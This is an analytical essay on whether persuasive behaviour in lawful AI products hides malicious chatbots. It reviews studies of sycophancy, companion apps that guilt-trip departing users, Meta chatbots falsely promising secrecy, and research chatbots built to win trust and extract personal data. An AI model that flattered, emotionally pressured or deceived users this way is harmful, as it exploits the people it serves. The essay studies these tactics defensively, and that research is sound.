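# How benign persuasive AI products can provide cover for malicious ones

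## The claim and the steps it depends on

Companies offer AI assistants for work, study, shopping, health advice and companionship. Many of these products flatter users, press them to act or try to keep them talking. Criminals and covert propagandists can run conversational AI that behaves in the same ways. The worry is that persuasive behaviour in lawful products gives cover to malicious ones.

Toronto Metropolitan University (2026) published an invented chatbot message that shows the difficulty, under the heading "Friend or stranger?". The chatbot notes that the user has averaged only 5.4 hours of sleep, links this to stress in the relationship now that the user's partner has gone back to work, and mentions a new sleep medication that insurance would cover with a $15 copay. It offers to book a telehealth appointment for 2 p.m. tomorrow, when the user's calendar is free.

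Suppose a health company's assistant sends a user a warm, personal message about a drug, with a link to book a doctor's appointment for the next day. The company may earn a fee for the referral, but the doctor and the drug are real. Now suppose a fraudster's chatbot sends the same message, but the link leads to a form that asks for insurance and card details. *Investigating Manipulative Applications of Generative AI*, from the Gradient Institute, includes a similar misuse scenario, in which a language model poses as a helpful assistant to collect personal information. The user can't tell from the text who sent the message or what will happen after they click the link.

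The claim has three steps. First, legitimate companies give their AI products persuasive behaviours such as flattery, urgency and emotional appeals. Second, as these behaviours become common in legitimate products, they become weaker evidence that a system is malicious. Third, people, automated detectors and regulators that relied on that evidence miss more malicious systems than they would if legitimate products used these behaviours less.

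The last step compares the actual world with one that has just as many equally skilled scam chatbots but better-behaved legitimate assistants. A rise in AI fraud is therefore not evidence for the claim on its own, since fraud could rise simply because the tools got cheaper. The claim also depends on the unstated premise that people were already treating the behaviour as a warning sign. This is a fairly safe assumption for urgency, which standard anti-fraud advice names. It is much less obvious for flattery or warmth from a chatbot, and if users never found these suspicious, flattery from legitimate assistants doesn't deprive them of a warning sign.

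Even where legitimate and malicious behaviour overlap completely, people may not miss more fraud. In *Thanks FedEx, This is Why we Keep Getting Phished*, the Australian security writer Troy Hunt describes a text message that looked like phishing, the practice of sending fraudulent messages in a trusted sender's name. It arrived in FedEx's name and demanded duty on a parcel, with odd capital letters, an unfamiliar payment link and pressure to pay. In a poll, 87% of more than 4,000 respondents judged it dodgy. It was genuine, though Hunt could confirm this only three days later, when an email arrived with the purchase invoice attached. The overlap therefore produced a false alarm rather than a missed scam. The cover claim holds only if at least some people make the opposite error and trust what they should have doubted.

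No known experiment tests the whole chain, from how legitimate AI products behave to malicious AI systems going unnoticed. Some of the evidence on the separate steps concerns AI, but much of the rest comes from research on phishing, security warnings and web design. That research applies to chatbots only to the extent that a conversation with one resembles a text message or a web page.

### Persuasion, manipulation and the meaning of "benign"

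The distinctions used here come from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), written largely by researchers at Google DeepMind. The paper defines persuasion as influence on a belief or action that the person could at least in theory resist. It distinguishes this from coercion, which works through irresistible incentives such as an imminent threat of violence, and from exploitation, which takes unjust advantage of someone's circumstances.

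Persuasion here includes both rational persuasion and manipulation. An AI system persuades rationally when it offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It manipulates when it exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception, which means instilling false beliefs, is one form of manipulation. But a chatbot may also manipulate a user without lying, for example by playing on their guilt, and the user may give way even after recognising the manipulation.

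El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice". Their example is a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and also shames the client's body. The sleep message also mixes the two. The hours of sleep and the $15 contribution are relevant facts, if true. The suggestion that the user's relationship is causing the insomnia plays on a sensitive subject, and it comes with a statistic about couples that the user can't easily check.

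From here on, manipulation means influence, intended or not, that works by hiding its purpose or exploiting a weakness rather than by giving good reasons. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) defines AI persuasion without reference to intent, because a system can change users' beliefs in ways its designers never planned. A company can therefore help provide cover for malicious products without deciding to manipulate anyone.

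A dark pattern is a design or conversational tactic that steers users towards the provider's interest and against their own. Familiar examples are pre-checked boxes and countdown timers on web pages. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a study of tools that protect users in AI conversations, points out that a language model can generate such tactics in real time and tailor them to each user. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to flatter users or agree with them regardless of merit. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) links it to training on consumers' preferences, since people reward agreeable answers and the system learns to give them.

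Here, "benign" means only that an identifiable company runs the product openly and within the law, and answers for it. The product may still cause harm. Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026), in *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, discuss the lawsuit that the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, brought against OpenAI. The parents allege that ChatGPT deepened their son's emotional dependence and gave him information about methods of suicide. The allegations concern a product that a well-known company offered openly to the public.

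The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, warns that manipulation can break the law when it causes people to act against their own goals. But legal limits usually come with thresholds. The European Commission's proposed ban on manipulative AI, as El-Sayed and colleagues quote it, applied only where the distorted decision caused or was likely to cause "significant harm". Companies can lawfully use a good deal of pressure and flattery below such a threshold, which could give malicious products cover. If the law instead banned every AI product from using urgency and companies obeyed, urgency would still be a sign of a lawbreaker.

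Cover would harm the victims of somebody else's system, which is separate from the harm a product does to its own users. Some of those victims may never have used the product that helped to disguise the system. The company that gains from pressuring its users bears almost none of the harm from cover, so it has little commercial reason to stop.

### Four routes to cover

The simplest explanation is statistical. Urgency is strong evidence of crime if almost all urgent messages come from criminals, but it becomes weaker evidence if legitimate assistants send them too. This is true even for a perfectly attentive reader, so training people to look harder for urgency would not help. On this account, the size of the effect depends on how often each kind of system sends urgent messages. Legitimate products would have to stop sending them, or users would have to rely on other evidence, for instance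 by contacting the company through a number they already have.

Habituation is a weakening response to something a person encounters repeatedly without consequence. It could do harm even when a warning sign is still informative. For example, urgency might still be far more common in scams than in honest products, but a user who has dismissed many harmless nudges might no longer notice another one. If habituation is the cause, the effect should depend on each person's past exposure. First-time users of AI assistants have had no chance to habituate, so if they miss malicious systems as often as daily users do, habituation is probably not the explanation. The natural remedies are to show fewer needless prompts and to change how warnings look often enough that people keep noticing them.

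A user may also notice the flattery, be able to describe it, and think nothing of it because chatbots talk that way. This is normalisation, in which people come to see a behaviour as ordinary and acceptable. If it is happening, people should identify the tactic correctly when a researcher asks but still rate it as unobjectionable. It could affect even people who have hardly used AI, since they learn from others what is normal. Teaching these users to spot manipulation would achieve little because they already spot it. They would need to hold products to a higher standard. Normalisation may affect designers too. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) raises the possibility, but does not report as a finding, that human-like cues in chatbots have become a normalised practice whose ethical problems designers do not recognise.

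Finally, lawful persuasive products may make malicious ones harder for institutions to catch, even if individual users stay alert. A filter that blocks every pushy or ingratiating chatbot will also block lawful products, so its operator has to loosen it, which lets some malicious systems through. A regulator that treats the behaviour as grounds for investigation will spend much of its time on companies that have broken no rule.

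Telephone fraud offers a close parallel. Fraudsters often call British numbers from abroad while making the calls look local, and phone companies try to catch them using technical data about each call. According to *Business communications*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), legitimate call centres do not always supply that data accurately, and some providers route domestic calls through other countries to save money. Both practices make legitimate calls look like fraudulent ones, so phone companies may block legitimate calls and find fraudulent ones harder to detect. The NCSC asks organisations, not the public, to address this by using few numbers, keeping them constant and publicising them, so that any other number stands out.

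### Who has made the argument

Security researchers made versions of the claim long before chatbots were common. Murdoch and Anderson's *Verified by Visa and MasterCard SecureCode* (2010) criticised a genuine system for approving online card payments. The system asked customers for a bank password inside a frame on the shop's web page. The frame had no address bar to show who was asking, although banks had told customers to check the address before typing a password. When one of the two researchers traced the frame to its source and rang the bank, the bank said it was a phishing site. The site belonged to the contractor that ran the system for many British banks.

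Criminals were already copying the payment system's sign-up form, and Murdoch and Anderson concluded that customers were being "trained in unsafe behaviour online". Their reasoning is nearly the whole cover argument, applied to payment forms instead of chatbots. They did not measure whether the training made anyone easier to defraud.

Others have since said the same of ordinary company messages. WeLiveSecurity (2018), ESET's news site, complained that organisations that should know better send messages that "actively groom recipients" to fall for attacks. Hunt's *When Bank Communication is Indistinguishable from Phishing Attacks* collects genuine emails and calls from three Australian banks that broke the banks' own advice or looked like fraud. PortSwigger's *When corporate communications smell phishy* stresses the opposite error, in which customers report real emails as fraudulent because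 marketers and phishers share some tactics. These pieces argue from examples, and two of the publishers sell security products. They show that the overlap exists, but not how much fraud it lets through.

In writing on AI, the closest argument to this one is in a paper by Narwane and colleagues. They borrow the media scholar Simone Natale's idea of "banal deception", which is deception built into the everyday working of a technology and helped along by its users. They argue that the same social cues a chatbot uses to assist people can also deceive them, and that routine use makes such influence normal. They focus on how a helpful product may mislead its own users, and do not ask whether it makes someone else's malicious system harder to recognise.

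Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, discuss how harm builds up. They propose investigating a scenario in which an assistant keeps validating a user's belief that other people cannot be trusted, in replies that would each pass a safety review. If such gradual change occurs, it could contribute to habituation or normalisation, but it would not by itself show that users become worse at telling one system from another.

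Forum posts on AI persuasion make related arguments. The summary of *Risks from AI persuasion* warns that training on naive customer feedback tends to produce systems that tell people what they want to hear. It also proposes that society learn to distinguish systems that manipulate from systems that usefully inform, and ban or label the manipulative ones. Together, these points come close to the cover argument, but the summary does not address whether the customer-pleasing systems make the distinction harder to draw. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* deals with AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. It argues that trusting the AI will mostly be in the user's interest, and that the danger is the user failing to notice when something is off, rather than falling for something like a salesman's pitch. In that scenario the system's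 own usefulness disguises it, whereas the cover claim concerns what other companies' products have taught people to expect.

Nobody appears to have argued the full claim for AI, that the commercial behaviour of lawful products leads people and institutions to miss malicious systems, although the literature is scattered and may contain a statement of it somewhere. The obvious remedy is to restrict persuasive commercial products, but Burtell and Woodside warn that if regulators bar commercial actors from certain persuasive AI technologies, persuasive power may shift towards states or criminals. If the cover argument is right, that shift would also have an advantage, because persuasive behaviour would then come mostly from those actors and would help to identify them. Whether easier recognition would outweigh the shift in power depends largely on whether people who recognise a manipulative system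 can also resist it.

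## The behaviours that legitimate and malicious AI systems share

Malicious AI can hide behind legitimate assistants only where the two behave alike. Researchers have documented persuasive behaviour fairly well in lawful products, especially companion apps, which simulate a friend or romantic partner. They know less about malicious systems, whose operators avoid audits. Most of the evidence on these comes from interviews with people who worked in scam operations and from two experiments in which researchers built deceptive chatbots themselves. Together, these studies can show that a behaviour occurs in both kinds of system, but they seldom show how much more often it occurs in one, because the researchers counted different things in different settings.

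### Flattery

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, then withdrew the update within days because it made the model too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a few days of this behaviour could affect a very large number of people.

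OpenAI does not seem to have intended to make the model flatter users. It trains its models by scoring their answers on several measures and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main measure, which had been limiting sycophancy. The model did well in the usual pre-launch tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. A lawful product can therefore come to flatter users by accident, but this much flattery was unusual enough for OpenAI to reverse the update.

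*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models from five companies for six dark patterns. It used 660 prompts designed to provoke the behaviours, and three language models judged the answers. Sycophancy was the rarest of the six, appearing in 13% of answers on average, with rates from 1% for Claude 3 Opus to 32% for Mistral 7B. An answer counted as sycophantic only if it was at least slightly dishonest in a way that reinforced the user's existing views, so effusive praise alone didn't count.

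The DarkBench percentages probably overstate how often ordinary users would meet these behaviours, because the prompts were written to provoke them. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (2025) tested how well six models recognise manipulation, rather than how often they practise it, and found them weak at detecting harm to users' autonomy. *CogManip* (2026) criticises safety benchmarks for still relying mainly on single exchanges. This applies to DarkBench, which took one answer per prompt and so could not detect flattery that builds over a long conversation.

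Longer records suggest that mild flattery is routine. *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, by Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, draws partly on the complete ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults. It describes a recurring loop in which general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude praise a request, answer it, and then offer to do more. One person told an AI companion that they gave up easily when things got hard. The companion replied that backing away was a smart way to protect oneself, and the person came to trust it more and ask for its judgement more often.

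The research on malicious systems discussed here contains no comparable count, and flattery appears in it as one element among several. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed a trafficking victim whose captors had taught workers to give their targets "emotional value". The researchers also built an AI that imitated a scammer, and a participant who had chatted with it for a week recalled "a very good listener, interested in everything I had to say", a description that a satisfied user of a lawful assistant might easily give too.

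### Emotional bonding

Companion apps sell a relationship, so their behaviour when a user tries to leave is more revealing than their warmth. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that users said goodbye in between 11.5% and 23.2% of chatbot conversations across three datasets, and more often in longer conversations. They then audited six popular apps, running 200 conversations on each. GPT-4o played the user, making small talk for four exchanges and then saying it was about to leave. Two of the researchers judged whether the app's reply was manipulative.

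PolyBuzz responded manipulatively to 59% of goodbyes, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.AI to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%, an average of 37.4%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the chatbot would suffer, pressed the user for an answer, or hinted at something worth staying for. Some described physically holding the user back, and a few ignored the goodbye. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness product run by a public benefit corporation. It produced no manipulative replies, which suggests that a companion app can be warm without pressuring users to stay.

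De Freitas and colleagues next tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. Some received a polite farewell, and the rest one of five manipulative replies copied from the audit. All five kept people engaged for longer. The most effective was a promise of "one more thing" before the user left. People who received it sent an average of 3.6 further messages, compared with 0.23 after the polite farewell. This gap appears to be the source of the paper's headline figure, an increase in engagement of up to 14 times. Time in the chat rose about sixfold, from 16 seconds to 98.

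Curiosity accounted for much of the effect of the "one more thing" message, and anger helped to explain the extra messages under every tactic. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that had continued, and in about three quarters of them the participant repeated that they wanted to leave. In a first meeting, these tactics keep people talking reluctantly for a minute or so. The experiment can't show how they affect someone who has talked to the same companion for a year.

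In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) studied such longer relationships by interviewing 16 people who had begun a romance with an AI between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen of them also shared excerpts from their chats. One companion kept asking whether its user really loved it. Another sent jealous notifications when its user went to visit a human boyfriend, including one that read "I could be better". On Character.AI, a companion threatened to kill itself when a participant wanted to end the relationship. Somebody had based that character on a mentally ill figure from a novel, so the company did not script the threat.

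A study of sixteen volunteers, some of whom the researchers found through their public posts, can't establish how common such conduct is. It does show that the conduct isn't confined to companion apps, since some participants had formed their relationships with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. One romance began after Claude added an acknowledgement to an essay thanking its "human partner". Kran and colleagues found a milder but far more widespread behaviour. On average, the models tried to foster a sense of friendship with the user in 77% of answers, often in ways that misrepresented what a chatbot is. The rate ranged from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B.

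Companies write some of this language themselves. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* quotes a message on Character.AI's account-deletion screen, which warned users that they would lose "the love that we shared". Because the message was part of the app's interface, it can't be attributed to an unpredictable model.

Romance-baiting scams depend on the same kind of bond. The scammer poses as a friend or lover for weeks or months, then draws the target into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Gressel and colleagues interviewed five victims and 145 insiders, most of them trafficking survivors whom gangs had forced to work on the scams. In one operation of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff made contact with targets and built trust, almost entirely by text.

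The researchers asked 34 of the insiders about AI from late 2024 into 2025, and all of them reported using ChatGPT daily. Workers used it to polish their messages, translate them and draft replies. None of the insiders described an AI running the whole trust-building stage, let alone a whole scam, and some said that trafficked labour was still cheaper. The researchers expect that to change as AI prices fall.

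Gressel and colleagues tested whether an AI could do the trust-building alone by asking 22 people to exchange messages with two strangers every day for a week. One was a human and the other was an AI posing as one, and both followed plans based on real scam playbooks. On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Participants complied with 46% of the AI's requests and 18% of the human's, and they reported trusting the AI more.

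The study shows that a language model can form a bond with someone and then use it to get something. The AI did this largely as companion apps do, by remembering what people had told it, taking an interest in their lives and checking in after a silence. The main difference from those apps was that participants thought they were talking to a person. The study doesn't establish that AI outperforms professional scammers, because the sample was small, the human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, and the AI and human partners recommended different apps.

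### Urgency

Anti-fraud advice warns specifically about urgency, but there is less evidence that legitimate and malicious AI systems share this behaviour than there is for any other compared here. DarkBench has no category for it. OpenAI's withdrawn update urged impulsive actions, but the company did not say how often.

Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, come closest to measuring these behaviours. In November 2025 they tested five of the most popular companion apps (Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi) on freshly reset phones, following a fixed script and noting every dark pattern they saw. They also left each app unused for 4 hours and then for 25 to see what it would send. All five apps pushed users to come back regularly, through daily rewards, unprompted notifications or messages expressing worry about the user's absence. Linky sent large numbers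 of unsolicited messages, and the researchers couldn't always tell whether they came from AI characters or from other people. When the researchers said they were cancelling, Nomi's character begged them to wait and said it would miss them deeply. This test used a single message per app, so it doesn't show how often such responses occur.

*Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology (an American civil-liberties organisation), lists pressured selling among 37 dark patterns that a chatbot might use (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026). The researchers collected patterns already described for websites, games and other technologies, kept those that could apply to chatbots, and looked for examples in current products. A tactic's inclusion therefore means that it is possible, and sometimes that somebody has seen it, but does not indicate how common it is.

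None of these studies audited an assistant that manages a person's calendar, inbox and shopping, like the one in the invented sleep message. Such an assistant has more reason than a companion app to tell people to act soon, and it will often be right, for example when an appointment slot is about to be taken. Findings about companion apps that sound lonely don't show how these assistants behave.

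The evidence that malicious AI systems use urgency is no better. Once a target trusts them, scammers create urgency by pressing for larger investments before the opportunity passes. But the insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed said that senior human specialists take over at this stage, which gangs consider too important to delegate. The AI in the week-long experiment made one harmless request on the last day, which is little evidence of how an AI would behave in a high-pressure sale.

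Companion apps mostly press people to stay or return, while scammers press them to hand over money before they can think. Someone used to a chatbot's emotional pressure is therefore not necessarily used to demands for payment. The difference is smaller when a lawful product makes money from emotional pressure. One user told Hiniker and colleagues that arguments with a companion quickly used up the free messages, "and then you have to pay". On present evidence, however, lawful AI products provide better cover for emotional pressure than for financial urgency.

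### Requests for personal information

Lawful chatbots have good reasons to ask personal questions. A health assistant, for example, needs to know about the user's health to be useful. But lawful chatbots also encourage disclosure in less defensible ways. The catalogue by Joshi and colleagues includes disguised data collection and false assurances of privacy. 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots* reports an example from the researchers' tests. A Meta AI chatbot invited them to share a secret, and when they asked it to promise not to tell, it answered "Cross my heart, won't tell a soul", although whatever a user types there goes to the company. Rauh and colleagues found that Replika begins with a long survey that covers mental health, and later shows the user a "diary" by the character, with some entries that seem designed to draw out more disclosures.

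*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison available between ordinary and malicious chatbots. The researchers randomly assigned 502 people to one of 12 chatbots, which combined three language models with four sets of instructions. The first set made the chatbot act as an ordinary assistant. The second made it ask openly for personal details, and the third made it help with the user's request before asking. The fourth, the "reciprocal" version, also made it respond with empathy, validate people's feelings and tell short stories about others in similar situations.

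More than 90% of the people who talked to a malicious chatbot disclosed personal data, compared with 24% of those given a form that asked for details in return for a more personalised chat. Part of that gap may come from the format, since a form shows all its questions at once and a chatbot can ask them one at a time. Most of the disclosures were fairly mild. People most often revealed their age, hobbies and country, and less often their health conditions and income.

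The differences between the malicious versions matter more for cover. The two blunter ones collected the most data, but people found their questions excessive and often lied to them. The researchers could confirm false answers from 40 participants, of whom 33 had talked to one of these two versions, four to the reciprocal one and three to the ordinary assistant. The reciprocal chatbot collected less data than the blunter ones but significantly more than the ordinary assistant. Participants trusted it as much as they trusted the ordinary assistant and found its questions equally relevant and justified.

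Users could have treated frequent requests for personal data as a warning sign. The ordinary assistant seldom asked for such data in about 85% of its conversations, whereas all the malicious versions asked often, and about equally often. People reacted when a chatbot asked directly, but apparently not when it asked sympathetically. This fits the claim that benign products provide cover for malicious ones, because people have learned to expect sympathy from lawful chatbots, but it doesn't prove the claim. A sympathetic human stranger might have had the same success before chatbots existed, and participants may have been more trusting in a university study than they would be elsewhere.

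### Hidden steering

The most common behaviour in DarkBench was "sneaking", in which a model changed the sense of a text when the user had asked only for a summary or a rewording. Kran and colleagues found it in 79% of answers, but it isn't necessarily evidence that models steer users towards goals they can't see. A model may distort a summary through simple error, and the distortion may not push the reader anywhere useful to the provider. Brand bias, in which a chatbot makes its own company's products look better, is a clearer case of steering. It appeared in 29% of answers, with rates from 1% for Mistral 7B to 64% for GPT-4.

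Companies also steer people through the buttons and menus around the conversation. Rauh and colleagues recorded 100 instances of dark patterns in how the five companion apps present choices. Just over half made one option much more prominent than another, for example by pairing a large "subscribe" button with a tiny "X". All five apps let users start on a feature before revealing that it cost money. General-purpose products steer people more gently. OpenAI introduced a pop-up suggesting that people take a break from long conversations, but 404 Media reports that the only available responses were to keep chatting or to say that the reminder was helpful.

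The purpose of romance-baiting is to steer the victim towards an investment. Scammers introduce their supposed financial expertise gradually, as a mentor would, so that the investment seems to grow out of the friendship. The AI systems in both experiments also had concealed goals. One was building trust to get an app installed, and the other was collecting data. They differ from a companion app that sells subscriptions in how much they conceal and what happens to the person afterwards, but neither difference is visible in a friendly message sent on the third day.

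### What remains distinctive of malicious systems

Some features of scams have no close counterpart in the lawful products these researchers examined. According to Gressel and colleagues, scammers persuade promising targets to move to an encrypted messaging app, away from the safeguards of the platform where they met. A company that wants subscribers has no reason to send them to somebody else's service. Scammers also direct money to fake investment sites that display invented profits. They may let the victim withdraw a little at first, then block larger withdrawals with made-up fees. Being asked to pay a fee to recover one's own money is strong evidence of fraud. Companion apps can have unclear prices and be awkward to cancel, but they sell messages, pictures and subscriptions.

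Secrecy does not reliably distinguish malicious AI systems from lawful ones. Scammers say that moving to a private app protects privacy, and the move helps isolate the target. But lawful chatbots also promise confidentiality, and some distance users from the people around them. A companion chatbot told one of Chen and Hiniker's participants that their parents might not understand how much a concert meant to them, but that the chatbot would always be there. Hiniker and colleagues encountered a companion chatbot that offered to help convince the user's parents to leave town. An explicit demand to hide the conversation from family or a bank might still distinguish scams from lawful products, but these studies did not test that.

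Posing as a human doesn't reliably distinguish malicious systems from legitimate ones either. The AI in the romance experiment was instructed to deny being an AI, while a company that openly sells an AI companion has already told its customers that it is one. But a legitimate product can still make claims in conversation that suggest it is human. One participant's companion insisted that it "truly existed", and 404 Media found Meta chatbots that claimed to be licensed therapists.

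The reliable differences therefore tend to lie in where the conversation moves and where the money goes, and to appear late. By the time a scammer suggests an investment, the target may have spent weeks growing attached. A chatbot designed only to collect personal data gives no such sign, because the harm is complete once the user has answered. For this reason, some defences use information from outside the conversation. Chen and Hiniker note that Meta is testing alerts on Facebook for friend requests from accounts that have few mutual friends or appear to be in another country, signs that don't depend on how charming the scammer is.

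| Behaviour | Legitimate products | Malicious use | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Routine praise; dishonest agreement in 13% of DarkBench answers | Part of scam training and of the most trusted data-collecting chatbot | Close, but nobody has measured the malicious side separately |
| Emotional bonding | Manipulative replies to 37% of goodbyes in five companion apps | AI posing as a friend won 46% compliance, against 18% for a human | Close |
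| Urgency | Pressure to stay or return in companion apps | Pressure to invest quickly, applied by human scammers | Partial, with thin evidence on both sides |
| Requests for personal information | Common for good reasons; an ordinary assistant seldom asked in 85% of chats | Frequent; over 90% of people disclosed something | Close in manner, different in frequency |
| Hidden steering | Brand bias in 29% of DarkBench answers; lopsided menus | Friendship that leads to a fake investment or an undisclosed request | Close in manner, different in purpose |
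| Moving the user to another platform | Not reported in these studies | Standard in romance-baiting | Distinctive |
| Fake investments and invented withdrawal fees | Not reported, though some prices are unclear | Standard in romance-baiting | Distinctive, but appears late |
| Secrecy | Promises of confidentiality; some isolation from family | Private channels; some isolation | Partial |

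## How a warning sign loses its value when legitimate products show it too

A behaviour that legitimate and malicious systems share can still be a useful warning sign, provided malicious systems show it much more often. The likelihood ratio measures how much more often. It is the share of malicious messages that have the sign, divided by the share of legitimate messages that have it. Bayes' rule, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then gives the effect of noticing the sign:

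odds of malice after noticing the sign = odds before × likelihood ratio

Before a reader checks for a warning sign, the odds that a message is malicious depend on the base rate, which is the share of all messages that are malicious. If one message in 100 is malicious, the odds are 1 to 99. A sign that is equally common in malicious and legitimate messages has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it leaves those odds unchanged, however alarming it looks.

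### An illustrative example

In this invented example, one message in 100 is malicious, and 60% of malicious messages are urgent. If 2% of legitimate messages are urgent, the likelihood ratio is 30, so an urgent message has odds of 30 to 99 of being malicious, or a probability of 23%. If legitimate companies then find that urgent messages increase sales, and 30% of their messages become urgent, the ratio drops to 2, the odds to 2 to 99 and the probability to 2%, even though the scammers haven't changed their behavior.

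| Out of 10,000 contacts | If 2% of legitimate contacts are urgent | If 30% are urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious and urgent | 60 | 60 |
| Legitimate and urgent | 198 | 2,970 |
| Chance that an urgent contact is malicious | 23% | 2% |
| Needless checks for each scam caught | 3.3 | 49.5 |

The last row matters to a user who can check a message before acting on it, for instance by ringing the company. Checking every urgent message is worthwhile if the loss from a scam is greater than the total cost of the needless checks made for each scam caught. At 2%, the loss must exceed about 3.3 times the cost of one needless check; at 30%, it must exceed about 50 times that cost. If a needless check wastes $5 worth of time, the break-even loss rises from about $16 to about $250. Ignoring an urgent message with $100 at stake is therefore careless at 2% but quite sensible at 30%, even for a user who has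 not become habituated to such messages.

The extra missed scams come from that sensible decision. A user who kept checking every urgent message would still catch 60 of the 100 malicious contacts, but would make 15 times as many needless checks. To stay at the old number of needless checks, 198, the user could check only one urgent message in 15, and if they picked at random they would catch about four malicious contacts.

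When the stakes are high, it matters little that legitimate products show the warning sign too. Someone about to transfer $20,000 should still make a check that costs $5. Legitimate products are therefore likely to give malicious ones the most cover when the potential loss is small, or when the user can't see it coming, as when a chatbot collects personal details one at a time.

Lawful companies can also weaken the sign just by sending more messages. If they send twice as many, and 2% are still urgent, the chance that an urgent message is malicious falls from 23% to 13%. The likelihood ratio is still 30, but the base rate of malicious messages has nearly halved.

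A falling ratio isn't by itself evidence that legitimate products provide cover for malicious ones, because scammers can also lower it by writing more calmly. They can also copy the marks of a trustworthy sender. Zheng and Becker, in *Checking, nudging or scoring?* (2023), point out that criminals tend to adopt trust signals once these become widespread, as they did with the certificates websites use for secure connections.

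### Ability and readiness

People can miss a scam because they can't tell it from a legitimate message, or because they need a great deal of evidence before they raise the alarm. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates the two. It measures the ability to tell cases apart with a quantity called d-prime:

d-prime = z(share of malicious messages flagged) − z(share of legitimate messages flagged)

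Here z converts a percentage into a distance along a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A d-prime of zero means the person flags both kinds of message equally often and so can't distinguish them. The theory has a separate measure, the criterion, for how readily a person raises an alarm. The criterion is the amount of evidence the person requires before calling something malicious.

In the example, a user who flags every urgent message has a d-prime of about 2.3 when 2% of legitimate messages are urgent, and about 0.8 when 30% are. The user is following the same rule, but legitimate and malicious messages have become more alike. (The bell curve is a simplification here, since each message is either urgent or not.) If the user then stops flagging urgent messages because most turn out to be harmless, their criterion has changed too, in addition to their reduced ability to tell the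 messages apart.

Advice to be more suspicious would lower the user's threshold for judging a product to be a scam. The user would catch more scams but also mistake more legitimate products for scams, and would be no better at telling the two apart. A study that reports only how many scams people caught therefore can't show whether they were skilled or merely wary.

### How resemblance affects the detection of phishing

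Phishing is the closest case studied in depth. In *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions* (2016), Canfield and colleagues used signal detection theory to measure how well people judge emails. They gave participants information about phishing and then showed them 38 emails, half of them phishing. According to *Gone phishin'* (2016), a summary from Carnegie Mellon University, participants identified just over half of the phishing emails but left about three quarters of the phishing links unclicked. Canfield explained that some people caught the vast majority only because they tended to treat everything as phishing.

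Scores on such tests may be a poor guide to people's computer security at home. In a later study, *Replication* (2017), Canfield and colleagues found that people's performance on the task was unrelated to whether malicious software, links or files turned up on their computers.

*What makes phishing emails hard for humans to detect?*, by Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues, tested more directly how resemblance to benign emails affects detection. It used responses from 818 people who had each judged 60 emails from a pool of 186 phishing and 53 benign ones. Three experts noted which emails had any of six features, such as urgency, an offer, a request for credentials or a misleading link, and an algorithm then grouped emails with similar features. People caught 72% of the phishing emails in the group most like the benign ones, and 90% in the group least like them. Every email in the least similar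 group was urgent. Across all the phishing emails, urgency nearly doubled the odds of people recognising the fraud.

Their explanation draws on a theory that people judge a new case by recalling similar past cases and how those turned out. On this theory, someone who remembers many harmless urgent messages would be more likely to trust an urgent scam, which is the effect the cover claim depends on. But Singh and colleagues used a fixed set of benign emails and compared phishing emails that resembled them more or less closely. They tested what happens when criminals imitate companies, but not whether people miss more phishing when the benign emails are pushier.

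Interviews suggest that people judge emails by comparing them with ones they know. For *Why People Still Fall for Phishing Emails* (2024), Jayatilaka, Arachchilage and Babar asked 19 students to think aloud while handling a fictional student's inbox. One trusted a phishing email because it was "similar to the emails that I know to be real" from the university's personnel office. Another accepted a notice about a shared spreadsheet because it looked familiar, and didn't think the sender's address needed checking. Participants also distrusted some genuine emails, in one case because of how a button looked. The sample was small and the researchers deliberately gave no frequencies, so the interviews illustrate this reasoning without measuring how common it is.

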